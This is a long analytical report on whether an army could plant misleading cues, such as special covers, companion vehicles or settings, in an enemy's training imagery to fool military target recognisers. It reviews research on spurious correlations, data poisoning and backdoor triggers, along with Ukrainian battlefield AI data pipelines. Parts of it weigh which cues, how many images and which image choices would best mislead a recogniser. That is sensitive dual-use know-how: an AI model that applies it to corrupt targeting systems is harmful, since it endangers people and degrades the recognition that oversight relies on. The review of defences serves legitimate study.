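| ResNet-50 with group DRO | 93.4 | 91.6 | *Breaking Spurious Correlations* |
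| ResNet-50 with last-layer refitting | 93.3 | 92.3 | *Breaking Spurious Correlations* |

The zero-shot figures come from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) and from Roder and Schweighofer. The two scores for CLIP show how much the version and set-up matter. The last two rows come from *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) and are close to the results first reported for the same methods. Neither zero-shot study included the largest commercial models, which might do better.

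The general models do badly partly because ordinary photographs already link seabirds with the sea, without anyone having planted the pairing. But backgrounds don't explain every error. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examined CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimals, a set of animal photographs designed to expose reliance on backgrounds, and traced many of them to unusual viewpoints, differences in scale and confusion between similar species.

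Evidence on self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, is less direct. Zaazou and Thomas measured how closely a model's internal description of a scene matches the sum of its descriptions of the object and the background, with 1 being a perfect match. The image-text models SigLIP 2 and CLIP scored 0.91 and 0.82, and the self-supervised models DINOv2 and MAE scored 0.66 and 0.73. Zaazou and Thomas suggest that the strong presence of the background in image-text models may explain their errors. The score doesn't measure classification accuracy, so DINOv2's lower score doesn't show that it would name more birds correctly.

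High additivity also makes a repair possible. Zaazou and Thomas paste each object onto many random backgrounds and average the model's descriptions, so that the backgrounds largely cancel out. They then train the model to produce that averaged description on any background. A last layer fitted on this model exceeded 90% accuracy in the worst group even when the Waterbirds training images contained no exceptions. The birds used to prepare the model came from the same photograph collection as Waterbirds, which made the task easier.

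They also tried the method on photographs of vehicles, including a task where every car in the training set stood on grass and every truck on water. They prepared the model on other vehicles, excluding trucks and motorbikes, and report that the protection carried over to those two classes. About 50 cut-out objects were enough for nearly the full benefit. An enemy could therefore prepare a model this way before collecting any images of the army it was watching.

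## Rare cues: experiments on how few images are enough

In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the misleading background. An army is unlikely to control that large a share of the enemy's images, so it matters whether a cue in only a few of them can also mislead a recogniser. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested this by marking as few as one image in training sets of 50,000 or more. They mention an earlier classifier whose training images included one photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background, and which then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

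### One to a hundred marked images

Yang and colleagues used three standard collections of small images: one with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, one with 60,000 of clothing, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. They chose a target class, such as aeroplanes, and added a pattern to a few of its training images without changing the labels. Some patterns were small marks, and others were random noise spread over the whole image at one of three strengths.

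The spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the network's probability for the target class by more than 10 percentage points. For example, if the target class is aeroplane and the pattern raises a ship's probability of being an aeroplane from 2% to 15%, the ship counts towards the score, even though the network may still call it a ship. The score can therefore rise well before the network starts giving wrong answers.

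With the strongest noise pattern, one to three marked images were enough to raise the score significantly on all three collections, for both target classes the researchers tried in each. But a single image does not work reliably. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) found that networks memorised some features that appeared once in training and missed others, perhaps because of randomness in training.

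Patterns that changed the image more tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.98. Small marks worked less well. A simple fully connected network could learn the largest of them from fewer than 100 images, but deeper networks (ResNets and VGG16) barely responded to it. Someone planting misleading context would therefore do better to use a background than a single fuel truck in the distance.

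Making the network give wrong answers took more images. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from all the other classes and measured how many the network still named correctly. The strong noise lowered this accuracy even for networks that had never seen it in training, because it makes any picture harder to read. Accuracy began to fall further when about 10 to 100 training images were marked, or roughly 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. Accuracy on unmarked test images barely changed, and all the CIFAR-10 networks scored between 87.6% and 89.3%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

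### Ten photographs in a natural setting

An army can't add digital noise to the enemy's files, so a second experiment is closer to its situation. NICO++ is a collection of 55,838 photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings, such as autumn, grass and water. Yang and colleagues chose a setting and deleted every training image that showed it. They then put back a few images of one target class in that setting, for example aeroplanes in autumn, and trained a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They tested it on other objects in the same setting and counted how many it mistook for the target class.

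The researchers ran nine trials with three settings (autumn, dim light and grass), and repeated each with different numbers of added images. Ten images, under 0.02% of the collection, significantly increased mistakes in five of the nine. For bicycles on grass, it took 20 images to do so. In all the dim-light and grass trials, 100 images were enough.

"Significantly" here means that the increase was too consistent to be due to chance. The increase may still be small, and an army that wants to hide a launcher needs the recogniser to be wrong most of the time. In four of the nine trials, ten images had no detectable effect. Without a copy of the enemy's recogniser, perhaps from a captured drone, the army could not tell whether its images had worked.

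### A cue that belongs to one class alone

Deleting the setting from all the other training images made this result possible. Autumn then appeared in only a few images, all of aeroplanes, so there were no conflicting examples. In the field, other objects usually appear in the same setting.

Suppose an enemy has 1,000 images of launchers and 49,000 of other things, and the army arranges for ten of the launcher images to show a cue. The other launcher images show the cue at the same rate as the non-launcher images. The table gives the resulting evidence ratio and the highest ratio the army could reach if every launcher image showed the cue.

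| Cue | Other images that show it | Ratio with ten planted images | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woods | 20% | 1.04 to 1 | 5 to 1 |
| Snow | 5% | 1.2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| An uncommon type of earth bank | 0.1% | 11 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| A cover used for nothing else | None | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Hiding ten launchers in the woods changes almost nothing. Even if the army hid every launcher there, woods would be at most 5-to-1 evidence of a launcher, because a fifth of the other images also show woods. An unusual cover is much stronger evidence. Even if one truck appears under it by mistake, the ratio is still about 490 to 1.

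However, an unusual cover is easier to notice. An analyst who sees ten launchers, and nothing else, under the same odd sheeting may record the sheeting as a way to recognise launchers, then wonder why the army made them so easy to identify. An engineer who searches the archive for features that appear with only one class would also find it. The army could make the cue less conspicuous by shrinking it, but the deeper networks barely responded to the small marks.

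A common setting can also be exclusive to one class of object for a while. If the enemy has only summer images of a region, the first launchers it photographs in snow are the only objects shown in snow, just as the aeroplanes were the only objects shown in autumn. This ends as soon as the enemy adds winter images of anything else.

A rare cue also works in only one direction. In the example, 99% of the launchers never had the cover, so its absence is almost no evidence of whether a vehicle is a launcher, and removing the cover from a real launcher would not hide the launcher. The army could put the cover on dummies to attract fire. To hide launchers, it would have to show the cover on a few decoys or trucks first and then move it to the real equipment.

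### Why the effect starts so suddenly

Yang and colleagues explain the early rise with a simple mathematical model. It has two equally common classes, and each image consists of two noisy measurements, one of the object and one of the cue. The cue appears in a share γ of one class and never in the other. A linear model, which works like a network's last layer, adds up the weighted measurements, and training chooses the weights that minimize squared error.

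For small γ, the amount by which the cue raises the model's score is approximately

rise ≈ *m* × γ / (γ + 2/*R*)

*m* is how far the model is from the correct answer when it uses only the object's own evidence, and *R* is the cue's signal-to-noise ratio, the square of its strength divided by the variance of its noise. When *R* is large, the fraction climbs towards 1 while γ is still tiny. In Yang and colleagues' examples, marking 0.4% of the class gives half the maximum rise when the ratio is 500, but it takes about 20% when the ratio is 10. The curve is continuous but very steep near zero, although they call the sudden change a phase transition at zero.

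If recognisers behave similarly, an army should use a cue that looks the same every time. A factory-made cover would need far fewer images than cut branches, which differ from one vehicle to the next and wither. Yang and colleagues do not claim that their analysis applies to neural networks. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) extends a related analysis to a simple non-linear model, which is still much simpler than an image recogniser.

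### Which images carry the cue

The *m* in the formula implies that a cue should matter more when the object is hard to recognise. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found this in a real network. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and noted which images it got most wrong early in training. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images of one class, which is 2% of that class and 0.2% of the training set, and trained the network again. To test it, they drew the same line on every test image of a different class.

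The network misclassified almost all of the test images when the 100 marked images were the hardest in their class, but almost none when they were the easiest. With the easiest images, the network relied on the line early in training but stopped as it learned to recognise the objects.

This result is the closest any of these experiments comes to a reliable exploit with a rare cue, and it depended on choosing the right 100 images. An army can't see which images are hard for the enemy's network, but it can guess that they are the distant, blurred or half-hidden ones. It would therefore gain little from parking a launcher in plain view under its special cover, and would do better to show the cover on launchers that are hard to make out. But this only works if the enemy's analysts label those launchers correctly, and they may find them just as hard to make out.

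Mulchandani and Kim also trained a network to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities. In the training set, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. Adding a few men with glasses significantly lowered the network's accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the images with glasses largely restored that accuracy, but removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, made no difference.

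### What reduced the effect

This suggests that the enemy could defend itself without knowing the cue, by discarding the hardest few images in each class before training. Mulchandani and Kim found that this worked when the cue was only slightly easier to learn than the object, with little loss of average accuracy. But when a cue is strong and appears in most images of a class, the hardest images are mainly those that contradict it, so discarding them would strengthen the planted pairing. To use pruning in that case, Mulchandani and Kim needed labels that showed which images carried the cue.

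Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, avoid the need for labels. They train one network to rely on the easy cue and a second to learn what the first leaves unexplained. This gives each image separate difficulty scores for its cue and its object, which they use to choose which images to keep. On Waterbirds, they report that training on the chosen 10% of images improved worst-group accuracy by about 11%. They didn't design the method for cues as rare as ten images.

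Yang and colleagues tested several defences against rare cues directly.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Penalises large weights in the network | Lowered the spurious score with little loss of accuracy, if well tuned |
| Input noise | Adds random noise to the training images | The same |
| Gradient clipping | Limits how far one training step can change the network | No help without losing accuracy |
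| Incremental retraining | Continues training without the marked images | Score almost unchanged |
| Group influence functions | Estimate what the network would have been without the marked images and adjust it | Score almost unchanged |

In their linear model, weight decay and input noise make the steep part of the curve gentler, so the cue needs more images to have the same effect. Neither fully prevented the network from learning the cue. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (Hartley and Tsaftaris, 2022) similarly found that regularisation, which includes weight decay, did not stop networks from memorising a feature that appeared once. Randomly shifting and flipping the CIFAR-10 images during training did not stop the learning either.

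After a switch, an enemy that discovers the trick might delete the planted images and train the network a little longer, but Yang and colleagues' results for the last two methods suggest that this won't work. A likely reason is that none of the remaining images show the cue, so the extra training doesn't correct the network's response to it. Training again from the beginning without the planted images would avoid the problem but take more computation. The enemy might also add images of the same cover on other vehicles. Kirichenko and colleagues repaired their networks with contradictory examples of this kind, though for a common cue instead of a rare one.

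### Larger and pretrained models

Most of the networks in the 2022 experiments were tiny by today's standards. Larger networks did not seem more vulnerable, since ResNets with 20 and 110 layers had similar scores. Pretraining on ImageNet did not fully protect the ResNet-50 in the NICO++ test.

Later work supports the result without settling whether it holds for large image models. Mulchandani and Kim confirmed that a few images can be enough, but their marked-image test used a small network, and Fazla and Hashemi restate the finding without repeating the 2022 tests. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a model that handles both images and text by placing a "favourite number" in training images where it was irrelevant to the task. After 100 passes through the data, the model partly retained the number, scoring about 70% on a measure where guessing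 would score 50%. This shows that such models can pick up incidental details, but not that the details would change how they classify an object.

A larger training set may not dilute a rare cue. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that nearly the same number of poisoned examples was enough for language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. If image recognisers behave the same way, an enemy can't protect itself just by collecting more pictures, unless some of them show the cue with other objects.

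## Companion objects: detectors that use what stands next to the target

Most of the networks described so far give one name to a whole image. Software that searches drone or satellite pictures has to find the vehicles first, so it is often a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and names the object. Analysts draw the same kind of boxes on its training images. Experiments with everyday objects suggest that drawing a box tightly around a launcher would only partly teach the detector to ignore the fuel truck beside it.

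### Why the box doesn't shut out the surroundings

In training, a box marks where the object is, but it doesn't limit which pixels the network can use to recognise it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) explain in *The Elephant in the Room* that a detector turns the image into a grid of features, then names each object from the features at its position. Each feature summarises an area that can extend well beyond the box. The box is also a rectangle, so it usually contains some ground and parts of neighbouring objects.

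In one of their examples, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. The label stayed the same when the researchers blacked out everything outside the box. It changed to "cat" when they also blacked out everything inside the box except the cat, and to "dog" when they filled the area outside with random noise. Pixels both inside and outside the box therefore affected the label, although this was a single image and no camera would record such noise.

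To measure the effect more widely, the researchers cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in another. They used detectors already trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and changed no labels. An elephant pasted into a living room sometimes went undetected, and in one position the detector called it a chair. The detector also sometimes missed a cup or a book elsewhere in the room. Across 29 images, the pasted object noticeably changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. At positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%.

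Most of the disturbance therefore came from overlap. A truck parked clear of a launcher would probably have little effect on a detector whose training images never showed the two together. An army that plants a pairing wants the two to appear together throughout the detector's training images, a case this experiment did not test.

### Accuracy without the usual companion

COCO already contains pairings that nobody planted, such as skis with skiers. Nemes and Jordan (2018), in *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories*, painted every object of one category grey in the test images, without changing the training labels, and measured how well two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLO, still found objects of other categories. They used average precision (AP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects, misnames them or reports ones that aren't there.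 The table gives the percentage of its normal AP that each detector kept.

| Object to find | Companion painted grey | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | People | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Toothbrush | People | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Skis | People | 70.9 | 84.9 |
| Knife | Dining tables | 76.6 | 62.7 |
| Bus | Cars | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Aeroplane | Trucks | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Train | Buses | 100.8 | 101.2 |

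Painting the people grey reduced snowboard detection more than painting the snowboards grey. With grey snowboards, YOLO kept 87.7% of its AP. A grey snowboard keeps its outline, and an outline under a person's feet was apparently enough for detection. Some of the loss may also come from the grey shapes, which look like nothing in the training images.

The detectors relied most on neighbouring objects when the target was small, thin or hard to recognise, and hardly at all when it was a large vehicle. Misleading context is therefore unlikely to protect an army's equipment if the enemy photographs it clearly and close up. But a launcher that covers a few dozen pixels in a satellite image may be more like a snowboard than a bus in a street photograph, so a detector may rely more on the objects around it.

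Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, found a larger effect in a classifier trained on lists of the objects in each image, without bounding boxes. The labels were again correct. In the training data, skis appeared with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29, so about 1.3% of the ski images were conflicting. For the 20 categories that depended most on a companion, the average score was 66.2 with the companion and 24.5 without it.

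Missing boxes may explain part of this large drop, but the researchers also picked the 20 worst categories. The photographs differed in other ways too. A skateboard without a rider, for example, appears from more varied angles than one with a rider.

Deleting the training images that showed both objects removed most of the pictures of the object, so the score rose only to 28.4 without the companion and fell to 28.7 with it. Giving ten times more weight to images without the companion produced scores of 30.4 without it and 60.8 with it. The researchers' own method, which reserves half of the network's features for learning from images without the companion, scored 28.8 and 66.0. *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, a 2021 reproduction, found a similar gap for most pairs of animal attributes, but the method improved accuracy without the companion in only 6 of the 16 pairs.

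### Current detectors in unusual company

Newer networks have narrowed the gap without closing it. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how strongly two categories *a* and *b* go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*a*, *b*) = log[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))] / (−log *p*(*a*, *b*))

Here *p* is the share of images that contain one category, or that contain both. The NPMI is 0 if the two appear together only as often as chance would predict, 1 if they always appear together and −1 if they never do. For example, if launchers and fuel trucks each appear in 10% of an archive and both appear in 9%, the NPMI is about 0.91. An enemy could run this calculation on its own archive to look for a planted companion, provided its analysts had labelled the trucks as well as the launchers.

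The researchers compared photographs of objects beside their most typical companions with photographs of objects beside their least typical ones. Detectors scored 5.4 to 9.5 AP points lower on the atypical photographs. The drop was largest for Co-DINO with a ResNet-50 backbone and smallest for Co-DINO with a larger backbone. Real photographs of odd combinations may also be harder in other respects, so the researchers generated 5,523 synthetic scenes in which they could choose the companions.

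In the series of scenes with unusual combinations, Co-DINO's score fell from 87.9 with no companions to 77.3 with four. With typical companions it fell from 90.8 to 85.5, so part of the drop came from having more objects in the scene. DINOv3, a classifier trained without boxes, fell from 92.0 to 48.0 with unusual companions but only from 91.3 to 88.6 with typical ones. The two networks differ in design and their scores aren't on the same scale, but this is the best evidence here that boxes limit the reliance on neighbours. In a separate check, human raters found 98.3% of the main objects without companions and 97.3% among objects never seen together in COCO, while the classifier fell from 98% to 67%.

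Training on images with unusual objects pasted in cut Co-DINO's average gap on the synthetic scenes from 6.3 points to 1.0. On real photographs, the same method cut it only from 9.2 to 8.8. The extra training scenes came from the same image generator as the synthetic test, so the first result may overstate the benefit.

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, changed the background instead of the neighboring objects. They took photographs of single objects, replaced the scene with one that contained no detectable objects, and tested five detectors. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, while false detections fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly reported nothing instead of mislabeling the object.

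Lowering the confidence threshold, so that the detector also reported objects it was less sure of, recovered only part of the loss. In the least suitable fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects for which the detector proposed any box in roughly the right place fell by 22.5%, but its confidence in the remaining proposals fell by only 3.3%. An enemy's detector might therefore miss a launcher moved to an unfamiliar setting, leaving no doubtful detection for an analyst to check.

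The detectors did best on backgrounds that appeared with the object about as often as chance would predict, and slightly worse on the most typical ones. The same pattern appeared in unaltered photographs, so the pasting can't fully explain it. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, scale and position, and that a familiar setting can violate them. The result doesn't fit the idealised recogniser in the first section, which always gains from the usual context. None of these tests involved false labels or deliberate pairings.

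### Ordinary objects as backdoor triggers

Work on backdoors has tested ordinary objects more directly. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) used 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers with seven everyday objects to attack face recognition. Objects such as sunglasses and bandanas worked well as triggers, and four leading defences against digital triggers failed. The attacker in such experiments also changes the labels, so a picture of one person in sunglasses carries another person's name.

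Collecting such pictures takes a lot of work, so Wenger and colleagues later looked for suitable pairs in two public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They built a network linking categories that appeared in the same photographs and searched it for objects that often appeared with many others. They then chose categories that seldom appeared with each other, so that the model wouldn't confuse the trigger with another companion.

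One trigger was "wheel", which could affect ten categories including aeroplanes, ambulances and tanks (though a wheel in a picture of a tank may well be the tank's own). Others were jeans and chairs. When one training image in five contained the trigger and had been relabelled, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 68% of test images that showed the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 72%. The best of four defences flagged about 65% of the relabelled images, but removing those and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

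These models were classifiers. Wenger and colleagues also describe an experiment by others in which store-bought T-shirts served as triggers for object detectors.

Much of the effect of such attacks comes from the false labels. In the first section's example, a table is relabelled "chair", so the table's appearance leads to an answer that training marks as wrong, and the model can reduce its error only by using the pencil. A launcher beside a fuel truck is correctly labelled "launcher", so the model can get the answer from the launcher alone, and the truck is worth learning only where the view of the launcher is poor. The 68% therefore doesn't show what an army could achieve by controlling only the scene.

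The search method could still help the observer, since Wenger and colleagues suggest using it to find spurious correlations. The observer would have to adapt it, because it favours objects that appear with many categories, while a planted companion would appear with just one.

Models can also acquire such weaknesses when nobody attacks them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 patterns that worked like backdoors in 56 ordinary models downloaded from the internet. Scanners built for deliberate backdoors found at most 65. The result is relevant to a planted pairing because no attacker had changed the labels. But the researchers based their search on 20 kinds of artificial attack, so the count doesn't show how many real objects would have the same effect.

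### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO tested poisoning on detectors of military vehicles. They collected 1,456 public images containing 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They digitally blended a small patch into a corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two versions of the YOLO detector and counted how often the patch made them report a military truck.

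The table gives the range of results, in per cent, across nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines missed and false detections and measures performance on clean images. Without poisoning, it was 94.2 for YOLOv3 and 94.9 for YOLOv10.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | F1 on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 20 | 87.9–92.2 | 5.2–10.0 |
| YOLOv10 | 30 | 79.9–86.1 | 17.3–39.4 |
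| YOLOv10 | 40 | 64.6–76.7 | 37.1–49.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 77.4–86.0 | 17.3–28.9 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 62.0–75.1 | 35.0–52.2 |

The attack therefore had to poison about a third of the training data to have much effect, and by then the detector was visibly worse on clean images. The detectors often mistook clean images for military trucks at a similar or higher rate than patched ones, and patch size made no consistent difference. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the false labels, rather than the patch, seemed to cause the errors.

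This is weak evidence either way on whether a planted companion vehicle would work. The army can't change the labels, which were probably the effective part of the attack, and a fuel truck is larger than a patch and stands beside the target instead of in a corner of the picture. The researchers imagine an enemy fixing real patches to vehicles or buildings it expects the other side to photograph, but they tested only digital patches. They used few images, mostly taken from the ground, in which the vehicles appeared fairly large. They think attacks that leave the labels correct would be much more dangerous if anyone could make them work on detectors.

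Their defence, also called AutoDetect, uses a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary photographs. The network rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so the method divides each image into small squares and flags the image if any square has an unusually large error. The researchers tested it on clean images and copies with a patch added. Its score on the military images was 0.941, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The best rival method they ran scored 0.902. In tests on COCO, AutoDetect barely detected patches much smaller than its squares.

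The method would probably miss a planted companion of any size. It detects things that don't belong in a photograph, and a lorry parked beside another vehicle is as ordinary as anything in its training images.

### Formations and convoy order

A search of machine-learning preprints found no experiment that used a formation, or the order of vehicles in a convoy, as the cue. The search did not cover defence conference proceedings, where such a test might appear. In the research on companion objects, Gairola and colleagues counted which objects appear in the same image but ignored where they stand, and Zlotnikov and colleagues left relations between several objects for later research.

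The closest measurement comes from a study that moved one object to another place in its own photograph. On average, the detectors kept about 94% of their average precision (AP), compared with 57% when the researchers rotated the object. This suggests that position matters less than the object's appearance, but moving one object differs from rearranging a column of similar vehicles.

A change of formation could also affect detection even if the detector hasn't learned the formation. Detectors usually propose many overlapping boxes, then discard those that overlap a higher-scoring one. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that when one box disappears, another that it had suppressed can return, and the effects can spread across the image. Vehicles parked close together could set off such changes, so a fair test would have to space them far enough apart to prevent overlap.

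A companion vehicle can influence the features of a single target, but a formation is visible only if several vehicles fall within the network's field of view. If the enemy cuts its satellite images into small tiles before training, many tiles will show only one or two tanks, too few to distinguish a staggered line from a straight one.

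## Ukraine, 2022–2026: covers, decoys and models retrained during a war

In the laboratory experiments, researchers fixed the training set before they tested the model. In Ukraine, both armies have kept changing how their equipment looks, while engineers on each side have kept adding new footage to their recognisers' training data. An army trying to maintain a planted pairing would probably face similar conditions. But most of the evidence from Ukraine is officials' claims and experts' opinions, with few measurements.

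### Tyres, stripes, shells and dummies

In 2023, Russian crews began laying tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*. Later photographs showed tyres on other aircraft, including an Su-34 strike fighter. DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024, Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing. The Russians also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside the real ones.

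Around the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow cruise missiles, Russia's Black Sea Fleet covered large parts of some warships in black, infrared-suppressing paint. According to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, the likely aim was to break up the ships' outlines so that the missiles couldn't match them.

In 2026, Ukraine stepped up drone attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, and by June some Russian trucks had bold black-and-white stripes. A truck with swirls instead of stripes appeared soon afterwards, according to Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Zebra Trucks*.

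Most covers on tanks are meant to keep exploding drones away from the hull, and crews on both sides improvise them. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article that relays reporting from The Telegraph, lists "turtle" tanks under corrugated-iron structures that look like sheds, and "dandelion" armour made of flexible metal rods that branch out from the vehicle. A tank under a shed no longer looks much like a tank, but that seems to be a side effect.

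Both armies have also set out dummy weapons, including inflatable and wooden ones. The War Zone wrote in 2024 that Ukraine had done this more than Russia. That same year General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, warned that an enemy would immediately discount a simple inflatable F-35. That is a problem if the dummy is meant to draw a missile, but it helps a planted pairing, because the enemy's analysts have to recognize the dummy to label it as a decoy.

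### A stored picture and a trained model

The tyres may be a defence against two kinds of software. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* describes one of them, which the Storm Shadow missile uses. Near the end of its flight, the missile aligns the view from its infrared camera with a reference model of the target. The simplest way to do this is to lay the reference over the camera image and calculate how well the pixels agree, from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for no relation. If tyres change 30% of the pixels to unrelated values that vary as much as the old ones did, the score falls from 1 to about 0.7. Whether the missile still accepts the target depends on the threshold its designers chose.

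Keeping tyres in place for months would not retrain such a missile, because it has no training set. However, if the enemy's planners built its reference from last month's satellite pictures, taking the tyres off the night before an attack would spoil the match. This resembles the switch in a planted pairing, but the army has to influence only one reference instead of thousands of training images, and the planners can replace the reference as soon as they notice.

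A trained recogniser fails on tyre-covered aircraft for another reason. Its training images show many bare aircraft and few or none under tyres, so the new image is unlike anything it learned from, or "out of distribution". Engineers can fix this by collecting and labelling pictures of aircraft with tyres and training the model on them.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. She was explaining why soldiers need to be able to relabel data and retrain models quickly. The War Zone treats her remark as confirmation that Russia was trying to confuse missile seekers, but in the passages it quotes, she did not say what Russia had intended or how she knew that the models had this difficulty.

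Tyres and stripes work against either kind of software because the enemy hasn't seen them before. A planted pairing works only if the enemy collects the cue, labels it and trains on it many times. Retraining makes a new paint scheme useless, but it would put a planted cue into the model.

### From drone video to a menu of targets

Ukraine has spent years collecting combat footage that can be used to train AI. By December 2024, OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, had gathered 2 million hours of drone footage, according to The Express Tribune's *Ukraine collects 2 million hours of drone footage to train AI* (2024). In March 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would open its combat data to allies who wanted to train drone software. He cited millions of annotated images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times,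 *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. By June, the footage open to allies totalled more than two million hours, with over five terabytes arriving every day, according to Ritters's *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026).

Only a small part of such footage becomes labelled training data. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million annotated frames. If those came from two million hours of video at 25 frames a second, analysts would have labelled about one frame in 36,000. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and the ministry adds new ones that have practical value in combat. An army planning a misleading pairing cannot control which frames are chosen. If analysts favour difficult or unusual pictures, they may choose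 more images that conflict with the pairing than a random sample would contain.

The ministry lists tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets among the contents, but not decoys. If analysts discard pictures of dummies, a recogniser never learns to associate a cue with decoys, and half of a planted pairing is lost. Analysts could often tell decoys from real targets, because the footage comes from attack drones as well as reconnaissance drones, and an attack drone films its target from a distance and then from a few metres away.

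UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a November 2026 New York Times report, describes how a company trains a model on Ukraine's war footage. The company chooses a type of target and assembles thousands or tens of thousands of images of it. It trains the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which it can't download the raw footage, and counts false detections and misses. A model that does well can go straight into a drone's fire-control computer, where the soldier who launches the drone can select "tanks" from a menu.

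The number of users is growing. About 30 Ukrainian companies work with Avengers Labs, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, another summary of the same report. Foreign companies pay nothing but must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army. Over 100 Ukrainian companies use a separate service, Brave1 Dataroom, which includes visual and thermal images of aerial targets, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom* (Hubina, 2026). According to *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), Britain became the first foreign partner on Avengers Labs in August 2026, and up to 12 British companies are to have access. Germany had made a deal for data from DELTA in April.

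This sharing would help an army that managed to plant a misleading cue, because the cue could enter the models of dozens of companies in several countries. Companies that see the data only through a sandbox would have less chance to notice it. But the images come from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, so the cue would have to appear consistently from every angle, by day and night.

Less is publicly known about Russia. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reports in *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) that the defence ministry has built a platform that gives drone developers combat data, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russian companies that sell to both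 civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models.

### The numbers officials have given

Ukraine's defence ministry says the detection software trained on its frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. That is the broadest official figure for recognition in this war, but it is of little help in judging covers because the ministry gave no breakdown by cover, season or type of target. If two-thirds of targets had no special cover and the software found 95% of those, it would still reach 70% overall by finding only 20% of the covered ones. A vehicle hidden from both people and software would not count as a miss, because the total can include only targets that somebody found. The ministry also did not say how often the software reports a dummy as real.

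The head of a company that built a model on Avengers Labs told The New York Times that false signals were below 5%, but he was describing results in training, not at the front. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, autonomous navigation raised the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. That gain comes from drones no longer needing constant control or a radio link in the final approach, and it doesn't measure how well they recognize targets.

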